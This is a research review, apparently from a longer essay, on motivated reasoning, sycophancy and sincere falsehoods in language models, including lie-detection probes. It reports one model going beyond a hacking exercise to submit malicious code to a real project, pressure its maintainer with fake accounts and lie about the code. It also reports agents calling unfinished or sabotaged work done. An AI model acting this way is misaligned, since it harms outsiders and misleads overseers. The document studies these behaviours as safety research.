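For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, including its reasoning. Each response received a score that simulated human preferences. Another copy of Llama scored compliance with harmful requests, and in the other settings a response earned a point if it recommended the rewarded option. Howe and Carroll then trained the model on the best and worst responses using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses labelled good or bad. They went through the training questions ten times.

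As training went on, the models followed the opposing principles less often. In their reasoning, they increasingly misread the principles or played down the conflict. One model, told to favour long-term benefit, recommended an immediate reward partly because the later one might not be needed in a year. Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to change.

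To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers rated 50 examples on the same scale, matching Gemini's score exactly in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. When they reduced the scale to two categories, Cohen's kappa was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where they divided the scale. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. All 50 examples came from one stage of training in one setting, so Gemini's accuracy elsewhere is less certain.

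Motivated reasoning increased over training in all five settings. It increased both in the model trained to play safe and told to take risks and in the model trained to take risks and told to play safe, so the bias followed whichever option training had rewarded. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on about 60 test questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the same trend in five settings is unlikely to be due to chance. They also found that motivated reasoning can mislead a small model assigned to check for violations.

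The main version of the test encouraged rationalization. Except in the setting with harmful requests, Howe and Carroll asked each model what it thought the correct response was before it worked through the principles. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, compliance was higher, but motivated reasoning still usually increased over training.

It is harder to tell whether the training also changed the models' beliefs. A person can become fonder of gambling without misjudging the odds. These models could earn the full reward without considering the odds, because the training rewarded the same option whether or not it had the higher expected value. A more informative test would be to describe a gamble without stating the odds and ask each model how likely the gamble is to pay off. If the model trained to take risks gave higher estimates than the one trained to avoid them,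 the training would have affected beliefs as well as choices.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of motivated reasoning before a model had written any of it. They gave three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. The models answered each question once without a hint and again with hints pointing to each of the possible answers. The hints came in three forms:

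- **Sycophancy.** The prompt said that an expert had indicated the answer.
- **Consistency.** The conversation showed the model as having already given the answer, and the user asked it to explain its reasoning.
- **Metadata.** A tag in the prompt labelled one option as the correct choice.

Mirtaheri and Belkin counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. Consistency hints caused the most switching and metadata hints the least. The models switched more on common-sense questions than on algebra, as we would expect if bias has more influence when the evidence is less conclusive.

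They then trained a probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning, to predict which responses would be motivated. They left out responses to the expert and metadata hints that openly mentioned the hint. The probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, was between 65% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. When a model gave the hinted answer, this early probe could tell whether it would have given that answer anyway about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could after reading the full reasoning.

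This result favours rationalization over self-persuasion, because the signal was present before the model wrote its reasoning. But the prediction isn't accurate enough to rule out a substantial effect from the reasoning. The probe may also have detected that the model was unsure, rather than that it had decided. Similarly, a lawyer may be able to tell before a trial which jurors will be easy to sway, even though it is the arguments that sway them.

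The result also doesn't show that the models disbelieved the answers they defended. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model could change its belief when it processes the hint and then write reasons for its new belief.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether reasoning affects a model's answers by replacing the reasoning with dots. They used five small models and four kinds of two-choice question, and looked only at answers that were originally correct. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of these answers changed. A probe could usually predict the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 90%. The probe did worse on logic problems (69% to 88%), where most of the models were more accurate when they reasoned first.

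Cox and colleagues also altered the activations of the models to push the models towards the wrong answer. The models often switched answers, and some invented facts to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A model's internal answer can therefore shape the reasons it gives. However, the researchers kept altering the activations throughout the reasoning, so they may also have changed what the model treated as true about Messi.

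Reasoning can influence the answer too. When Cox and colleagues replaced each model's own argument with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. The models could answer these questions about as well without reasoning. A bad argument can therefore change a settled answer, as self-persuasion would require, although the models may only have been keeping their answers consistent with the preceding text.

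How closely a model's written reasoning tracks its internal answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared how early a probe could identify the final answer with how early another model could identify it by reading the reasoning. On questions that mostly required recalling facts, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, while the text still read as if the model were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and its written reasoning developed at almost the same rate. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller in GPT-OSS. Passages where a model backtracked or had a sudden realization appeared almost only in responses where its internal confidence also shifted a lot.

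If this pattern extends to convenient claims, a model would mostly rationalize when it already has an answer, and could persuade itself when it has to work one out. Boppana and colleagues also found that probes could identify answers earlier in larger models, so a small shopping assistant may depend more on its reasoning than a large one.

A probe that seems to show a decision during a model's reasoning may only detect the answer the model is about to name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, took probe readings just before a model named a wrong candidate answer in its reasoning. One probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while another identified the model's final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next name, so the problem isn't universal. It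 matters less for Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probe, which predicted whether the model would switch answers, not which answer it would name.

### How a user's opinion displaces a known answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also traced how an opinion in the prompt affects the answer as it forms in the network. The study gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each with a user's incorrect opinion. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Random guessing would produce agreement 25% of the time.

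Models agreed almost equally with users who described themselves as beginners and those who described themselves as experts. Yao and colleagues, however, found that models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, so the effect of authority seems to depend on how the prompt describes it. The choice of pronoun had a clearer effect, with models agreeing an average of 13.6% more with "I believe" statements than with "they believe" statements.

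Wang and colleagues then used a method called the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the first ten layers did not strongly favour either the correct answer or the user's. Later layers came to favour the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, but when the user gave one, the user's answer became dominant at around layer 19.

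They describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But they also observe that when the prompt contained an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. The opinion may have kept the model from retrieving what it knew, rather than overriding an answer it had already retrieved. The model would then be wrong without lying, and could answer correctly in the next conversation. The logit lens can't show which happened, because it measures which answer the model is inclined to give, and a model can represent a fact that it isn't about to state.

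To test for causation, Wang and colleagues copied activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Copying from the neutral run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. They made the swap at the last layer, from which the model computes its output directly, so the result confirms that the shift is present by that layer but doesn't show where it began.

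Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for a sign that models register the user's mistake. The study examined 12 open models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements presented alone also responded most strongly to users' false opinions. Turning off these shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with users when they are wrong, and it can still judge facts without them.

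Pandey concludes that a sycophantic model detects the user's error and agrees anyway. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings, because a model could detect the error even if its answer leans towards the user's from the start. But Pandey located the error signal by averaging over 200 pairs of prompts, and Gemma normally rejected most false opinions, so the signal could be weaker in the conversations where Gemma agreed.

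A statement of opinion may contain no error for a model to detect. Pandey found that agreeing with a user's opinion involved many of the same heads but a different direction in the activations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions had similar representations in a Gemma model and more distinct ones in a Llama model. A signal of factual error is therefore unlikely to show whether an assistant believes that a phone "will suit you".

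### Models that play partisans

Assigning a model a persona in a prompt can also bias its reasoning toward conclusions that suit the persona. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, assigned eight personas, based on political and demographic attributes, to eight models and gave them two tasks from studies of people. Models with a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than models without one. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to judge numerical evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. The 90% is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 76%. Prompts intended to reduce the bias mostly failed.

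These errors resemble human motivated reasoning, but a model should also make them if it is playing a partisan well. It may be imitating both the partisan's existing beliefs and the wish to protect them, with little change in what it represents as true, like the models that played historical figures in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. Asking Dash and colleagues' models the same questions again without the persona would show whether any of the bias remained.

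### GPT-4o and cognitive dissonance

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with the kind of experiment psychologists have used to study cognitive dissonance in people. GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, the researchers told it to ignore the previous task and give its true perceptions, then asked it to rate Putin in four ways. Its ratings were 3.8 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after a hostile one.

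A second study, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o seemed to have a choice. In half the runs, the researchers told it which essay to write. In the rest, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. The gap between the favourable and hostile groups was 3.2 standard deviations without a choice and 4.2 with one. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain the effect of choice.

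Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are far larger than those found in people, but the comparison is misleading because the effects are measured in standard deviations. GPT-4o's repeated answers vary less than different people's opinions of Putin, which makes any difference between its ratings look larger. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after choosing the favourable essay than after choosing the hostile one. It also reports similar results for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

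In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study in three ways. In some runs they supplied the essay themselves, so GPT-4o had no behaviour of its own to justify, but its ratings still followed the essay. They argue that a model's answers depend on all the text in its context, whoever wrote it. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they never claimed the model was sentient, and that new data refute the criticism.

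The critics convincingly explain the basic shift but not the effect of choice, and the study they repeated did not vary choice. Lehr and colleagues take that effect as a sign of something that works like a human self. The illustrative model of rewarded speakers suggests a simpler explanation. People who choose to praise a leader are more likely to admire that leader than people who are ordered to, so a model that has learned to predict text should predict a more favourable rating after a free choice. Inoculation prompting relies on the same difference between chosen and ordered behaviour.

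GPT-4o also responded to choice more reliably than the people in Vaidis and colleagues' replication, on whom choice had no significant effect. The model may have learned the effect partly from the many textbooks that describe it. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that cognitive dissonance is not known to be embedded in language the way biases about groups are.

The shift in GPT-4o is temporary because a new conversation would start without the essay, whereas the debaters' shift mostly lasted until the next day.

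### Effects of training and effects of the prompt

Of these experiments, only Howe and Carroll's shows motivated reasoning growing during training. The experiments with hints, opinions, personas and essays changed the prompt but not the weights, so they show how a finished model responds to pressure, but not whether preference training made it respond that way. Three of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) had not gone through preference training but still often agreed with users' wrong opinions, so such training isn't necessary for the effect.

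Pandey's study also includes evidence about training that reduces sycophancy. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B uses the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B with updated post-training. It was sycophantic about a tenth as often as Llama 3.1, but it still had the shared heads. Pandey also used DPO to reduce sycophancy in two small models, by 93% in one and 46% in the other. This training barely changed how well a probe transferred between judging statements and responding to users.

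This is good evidence that preference training can change how often a model agrees with a falsehood without greatly changing how it represents the error. But the training rewarded resisting false claims, so it created no incentive to believe them. Rewarding agreement could have a different effect, particularly on claims with weak evidence.

Training on written reasoning could also turn rationalizations into beliefs. Howe and Carroll trained on whole responses, so a high score made the reasons in a response more probable as well as the answer. Suppose a shopping assistant gives each customer a different argument for its claims about 5G, and most of the arguments assume that modern phones have every common feature. Similar variety helped Slocum and colleagues' documents install beliefs. Researchers could test this by training one copy of the assistant on full responses and another on the same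 answers without the reasoning, then giving both the warehouse task.

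## Convenient beliefs in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they had rewarded or put in the prompt. When a deployed model says something false and convenient, investigators have only its written reasoning, its actions and its answers to later questions. There is enough evidence to examine two kinds of case. In one, a model attacked strangers and described them as part of an exercise. In the other, agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) report unfinished work as finished.

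### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that the attempt did no real-world harm.

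Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", meaning characters invented by the organisers. The label was false but convenient, because attacking invented characters, unlike attacking strangers, would be part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the institute first disclosed the incident in August, it did not know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

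The model also told at least one plain lie. Semafor reports that it told people the malicious code was an innocent mistake, but Mythos 5 had written the code itself and planned how to disguise it. It is much harder to determine whether the model believed that the maintainer was an invented character.

### Telling the model that its target was real

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so from time to time a summary replaces the earlier part. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used these summaries to test how the model's claim affected its behaviour. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added corrections, such as that the exercise did not cover the maintainer and that the attack would have consequences for real people. They then either let the model carry on for up to 50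 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it a direct question. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no corrections to 16.

With about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked as often as before, including in all 25 runs with 16 corrections. The researchers counted preparing an attack as attacking. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so it had evidently been reading the summary and could act on it. The direct order stopped it far more reliably than information about who would be hurt.

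Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Belief or excuse

Attacks did not become rarer as the model's answers changed. They should have if believing the maintainer was simulated had allowed the model to attack, so its claim that the maintainer was simulated looks more like an excuse.

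Yet a model that needed an excuse would presumably give one each time. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The other runs fit indifference better than lying, since whether the maintainer was real seems not to have affected what the model did. A direct question also draws attention to the maintainer, so a model could answer it sincerely without having considered the matter while working.

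Mythos 5's arguments were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, found in 90% of answers, was to infer that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 21%, the model cited the project's match with the exercise's theme as evidence, even though it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because no proper exercise would authorise an attack on one.

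All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning. This doesn't settle whether it believed the result. Sid, the lovestruck man in Mele's example, also reasons badly towards a conclusion he likes, and he believes it.

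As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 corrections in place. The researchers had another Claude model assess what the tools had returned in the meantime, and it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for a link in one. We would expect this pattern if the model had persuaded itself, but also if it was keeping its answers consistent with what it had already done.

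The investigation lacked a comparison in which the false conclusion was inconvenient. Random assignment to sides provided one in the debating study. A similar test here would give two copies of the model the same evidence about the maintainer, but arrange the task so that only one copy would benefit if the maintainer were simulated. Without this comparison, some of the errors could come from the model expecting hacking exercises to be simulated, as they usually are.

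### The same model in another exercise

In September 2026 Anthropic published its analysis of a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems during an exercise. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model had clearly read only 1% of them as real.

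Part of this gap is reasonable. Suppose the prompt leads the model to start with odds of 99 to 1 that everything is simulated. A result ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation should lower those odds to 9.9 to 1, so the model should still think a simulation 91% likely. A fresh copy that starts with even odds should see the same result and think the system 91% likely to be real. But the evidence should add up, so after three independent results of that strength, the first model should think a simulation only 9% likely.

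Mythos 5, by contrast, acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions soon after it settled on its plan, but in almost none by the time it carried the plan out. When a summary later replaced the earlier text in its context, the figure rose to about 40%. The model's weights had not changed, so much of its certainty must have come from the accumulated text. This resembles GPT-4o's temporary change of view after writing an essay more than a belief instilled by training.

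Mythos 5 showed some signs of concealment. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. If the model were sincere, its answers shouldn't depend on who would read them. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested that they were real. But the tool can produce false sentences, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

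The most useful test for telling a belief from an excuse is whether correcting the claim changes the action. Anthropic replayed parts of three incidents with corrections added:

| Model and its convenient claim | Correction | Continued without it | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the internet is simulated | Signs of a real system | About 45% | About 45% |
| | A flat statement that the host is live on the public internet | About 45% | 0% |
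| Opus 4.7: the exercise authorises access to this company | A record showing that the company is real | 69% | 67% |
| | A notice that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Internal research model: the internet is a replica | A statement in its own reasoning that the target is real | 94.5% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so proof of this did not change its actions, but a notice about permission did. Its false belief about authorisation seems to have been sincere, though careless, because its actions depended on it. The same seems true of the research model's belief in a replica.

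Mythos 5 is harder to classify. With signs of a real system, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but there was no clear effect on what it did. Only the flat statement stopped the original attack, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. Whether the target was real seems to have made some difference to the model, but like Ditto and Lopez's students, it seems to have needed far more evidence to accept an unwelcome answer than a welcome one.

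This looks inconsistent with the institute's replays, where 16 corrections had no effect. The position of the correction may explain some of the difference. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after reading it. The institute's corrections were in a summary, which was further back in the model's context after each step.

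Anthropic said in July that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of what Claude said.

The thought that "this is only a test" can also make a model behave better. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. The newer model more often suspected that it was being tested for alignment, which may be why it behaved well. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, activation readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That comes close to Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, and here the model's belief that it is being tested is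 true. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

### Work reported as finished

A more ordinary convenient claim is that a job is done. Suppose a coding agent tells a user that it has fixed a bug and that all the tests pass. The log shows which commands it ran. If the tests failed, the agent had the results in its context, although it may have misread them or lost them in a summary. If it never ran the tests, it may have been bluffing or may have assumed that they would pass. If the tests passed but did not cover the bug, the agent was probably sincerely mistaken. A user who doesn't check will give all three reports the same rating.

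A model's private reasoning sometimes shows whether it believes what it reports. UK AISI compared what models told users with what they wrote in their reasoning, in tests where the history already included reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its account to the user disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An agent that plans sabotage and describes the work as harmless is asserting something it doesn't believe. But these figures don't measure how often this happens in everyday work, and the comparison can't detect the error when an agent wrongly thinks it has finished, because its reasoning and its report then agree.

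OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking to reveal, on request, any violations in its latest response. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that they trained the model on ordinary tasks three quarters of the time. In the remaining episodes, the model did the task and then reported whether it had followed the rules, and they trained it on the report instead of the task. Admitting a violation therefore need not reduce the model's reward for the task.

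This weakens the motive to lie about a shortcut, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the model hasn't noticed. Suppose an agent falsely reports 100 times that it finished its work, knows the report is false in 50 of those cases, and confesses to 90% of those 50, or 45. If further training made it sincerely believe 30 of the 50 reports, it would confess to 90% of the remaining 20, or 18. Users would still receive 100 false reports, but anyone counting confessions would think the agent had improved.

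Training also shapes a model's confessions and the other answers that investigators rely on after an incident. In 75% of its first answers, Opus 4.7 claimed authorisation to enter a real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. It may have recognised its mistake, or given way to a pointed question, as sycophantic models do. By contrast, when Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

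### Whether training produced the bias

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete a task, regardless of the evidence. This resembles the possibility that rewarded rationalizations turn into beliefs, but the reward would come from finished tasks rather than from people's approval. The researchers had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

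Anthropic, which could examine its own training, did not find a single root cause. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on. This counts against the simplest version of the institute's hypothesis, in which rewards for finishing tasks steadily make the bias worse. The rewards could still have preserved a bias the model had acquired earlier. Testing this would require a copy of Mythos 5 trained the same way but without those rewards, which neither investigation had.

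## What lie tests miss when belief and assertion agree

Suppose two AI shopping assistants each tell a customer that a phone has 5G when it doesn't. The first knows the claim is false, while the second believes it because training on customer ratings has made it too optimistic about unlisted features. Both customers buy the wrong phone, but a test that compares what an assistant says with what it believes will catch only the first assistant.

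*Truthful AI* defines three properties that help to explain this. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because

$$\text{it states } S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it believes } S \;\Rightarrow\; S \text{ is true}$$

Lie tests check whether a model's assertions match its beliefs. An assertion shift breaks that match, but after a belief shift the model still says what it believes, even though the belief no longer matches the world. *Truthful AI* calls a belief shift that gets a system past honesty checks "strategic delusion". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also separates honesty from truthfulness. An honest agent can say false things because it lacks information or because its picture of the world is wrong.

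### Four assistants and four tests

The table below compares an honest assistant that has true beliefs with three faulty ones. Its entries hold if every test works perfectly and the lying and indifferent assistants know the phone lacks 5G.

| Assistant | Probe | Consistency across contexts | Performance where accuracy pays | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Belief matches claim | Same answer in the shop and the warehouse | Right | Claim is true |
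| Lying | Belief contradicts claim | Claims 5G in the shop, bundles a 4G plan | Right | Claim is false |
| Indifferent | Belief and claim are unrelated across many phones | Answer in the shop doesn't predict the plan it bundles | Right, if it uses what it knows | Many claims are false |
| Sincerely wrong | Belief matches claim | Claims 5G in the shop, bundles a 5G plan | Wrong | Claim is false |

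The probe and the consistency test detect no lie in either the honest assistant or the sincerely wrong one. Rewarding accuracy does separate them, since an assistant that misjudges the phone will answer incorrectly even when a correct answer is rewarded. But only someone who already knows which phones have 5G can score the answers, and the failure will look like ordinary ignorance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would classify it that way, because it calls assertions that contradict a system's beliefs dishonesty and a failure to form accurate beliefs incompetence. A developer who accepted that diagnosis might give the assistant more data about phones and keep training it with the ratings that caused the problem.

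Checking claims against outside evidence exposes all three faulty assistants but doesn't distinguish them. Combining the tests narrows the possibilities. An assistant that makes false claims is probably sincere if it also loses its bets and the probe finds no mismatch. But an assistant with an outdated catalogue would produce the same results, so we would need further evidence to show that training caused the error.

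The result of a lie test can also depend on when it is run. *Trilemma* (2026) examined agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. In 20 cases, an agent acknowledged in its reasoning that a claim was false but sent it anyway. In 18 of these, the agent reasoned away its doubt before sending the claim, and in 12 of the 18 it came to treat the claim as true. A test that compared belief with assertion at the moment of sending might have passed those 12 agents. These counts depend on a judge's interpretation of the agents' reasoning, so some of the 12 may have been rationalizing a claim they still disbelieved.

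### Why it is hard to establish what a model believes

Real lie tests are imperfect, and researchers struggle to measure their accuracy. To evaluate a lie detector, they need examples they can confidently label as lies or honest statements. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack such examples, because each label depends on a claim about what the model believes.

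Researchers told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which looks like a lie, since it gives its real name in other conversations. But the researchers found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim, and the effect was different when the prompt only asked it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, anyone who had labelled the statement a lie would mistakenly mark a lie detector wrong for finding no lie.

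Another prompt cast Gemini as a secret service agent questioned by the president about a security breach. Gemini wrote a scene, including descriptions of its own posture and voice, in which it assured the president that everything was secure. With prompts of this kind, telling a model to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its usual identity. Gemini probably never believed that it was a secret service agent, and it is debatable whether false statements made while playing a role count as lies.

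Smith, Chughtai and Nanda trace the difficulty to how we infer beliefs from behaviour. If we know roughly what an animal wants, we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of its goals as well as its beliefs, and in ordinary conversation it does almost nothing except make more statements. The warehouse task helps because bundling a plan is an action with a clear purpose, but the assistant could be playing a role there too.

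Researchers often work around this problem by measuring a belief in one setting and assuming that the model keeps it in another. But if preference training has changed what a model believes, researchers who assume that it still believes what it learned from its original training text will mislabel its sincere falsehoods as lies.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that training may already have changed what some models believe. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. They also point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a verified set of lies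 can contain only lies that some method already catches.

Cooney and colleagues then trained their own models and checked the beliefs more carefully. Some of the models treated every user as female, or every user as male, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. One translated an English sentence about going to the bakery into French with the feminine endings for a female speaker. On new tasks of this kind, the models acted on the belief in 60% of cases in one version and 78% in a newer one. Detectors that read activations or answer probabilities did much worse on the whole set of trained models than on models prompted to lie. The median accuracy of one well-known type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples whose reasoning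 showed the belief.

Newer probes outperform the older ones. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of the models had it. The best probe distinguished its lies from the other model's honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%, although the visible text didn't show which model was lying.

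This is strong evidence that probes can detect some lies that no reader could. But even a perfect version of the same probe would fail to flag a sincerely wrong assistant, because Hollinsworth and colleagues built it to find statements that a model believes are false. One way they establish what a model believes is to remove whatever pressure favours the false answer and ask again. An assistant that sincerely believes the product has 5G will repeat the claim with no customer present, so this method correctly labels it sincere. They also assume that a model believes clear evidence in the conversation, such as a tool's result, and under that rule an assistant that had misread the feature table would count as lying.

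### Whether a sincere falsehood can be deceptive

Definitions of deception also disagree about the sincerely wrong assistant. *AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the traditional definition of lying as saying what you believe is false because you intend the listener to believe it. The sincerely wrong assistant believes what it says, so this definition excludes it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defines lying more broadly, as asserting what one does not believe. His definition also excludes the sincerely wrong assistant, but it covers an indifferent assistant that has no view about the phone.

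Park and colleagues define deception differently, as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs of its own, partly because researchers dispute whether AI systems have any, and partly because the risk to users doesn't depend on whether they do. By this definition, the sincerely wrong assistant is deceptive if its false claims follow what customers reward, but the assistant with an outdated catalogue is not, because its errors serve no purpose.

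A sincere assistant that is only trying to inform its customers can still deceive them under Park and colleagues' definition, which doesn't depend on intentions. The false beliefs must be systematically related to some outcome involved in the system's training or functioning, and high ratings are such an outcome. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intentions aside but adds that the deception must benefit the system. That condition is easy to apply while ratings are still changing the assistant's weights, and harder once training has ended.

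*Truthful AI* defines an AI system's lie as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Researchers could test for this without measuring belief, by comparing many slightly different situations and checking whether the statement changes with the facts or with what would benefit the speaker. Liang and colleagues varied only the facts in their marketplace experiment. Training cut the gap between Llama-3-8b's claims about present and absent features from 76 percentage points to 30. A further experiment could keep the facts fixed and vary what the customer hopes to hear.

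The main weakness of definitions based on effects is their breadth. Park and colleagues include models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, because they learned to imitate human writing. That puts an inherited mistake in the same category as a planned fraud. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda focus more narrowly on systems that try to cause false beliefs in order to accomplish something, and they exclude flattery. They argue that developers can measure flattery from behaviour and train against it, whereas a model that deceives strategically might try to defeat the measurement.

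A sincerely wrong assistant won't try to defeat a test, but someone still has to think to check its claims against the facts. The definition by Park and colleagues therefore seems better for protecting customers, since a developer can't avoid it by producing an assistant that believes its own sales talk. Belief still matters when choosing a remedy, because developers can try to get a lying assistant to give the right answer it already has, but they have to teach a sincerely wrong one that answer first.

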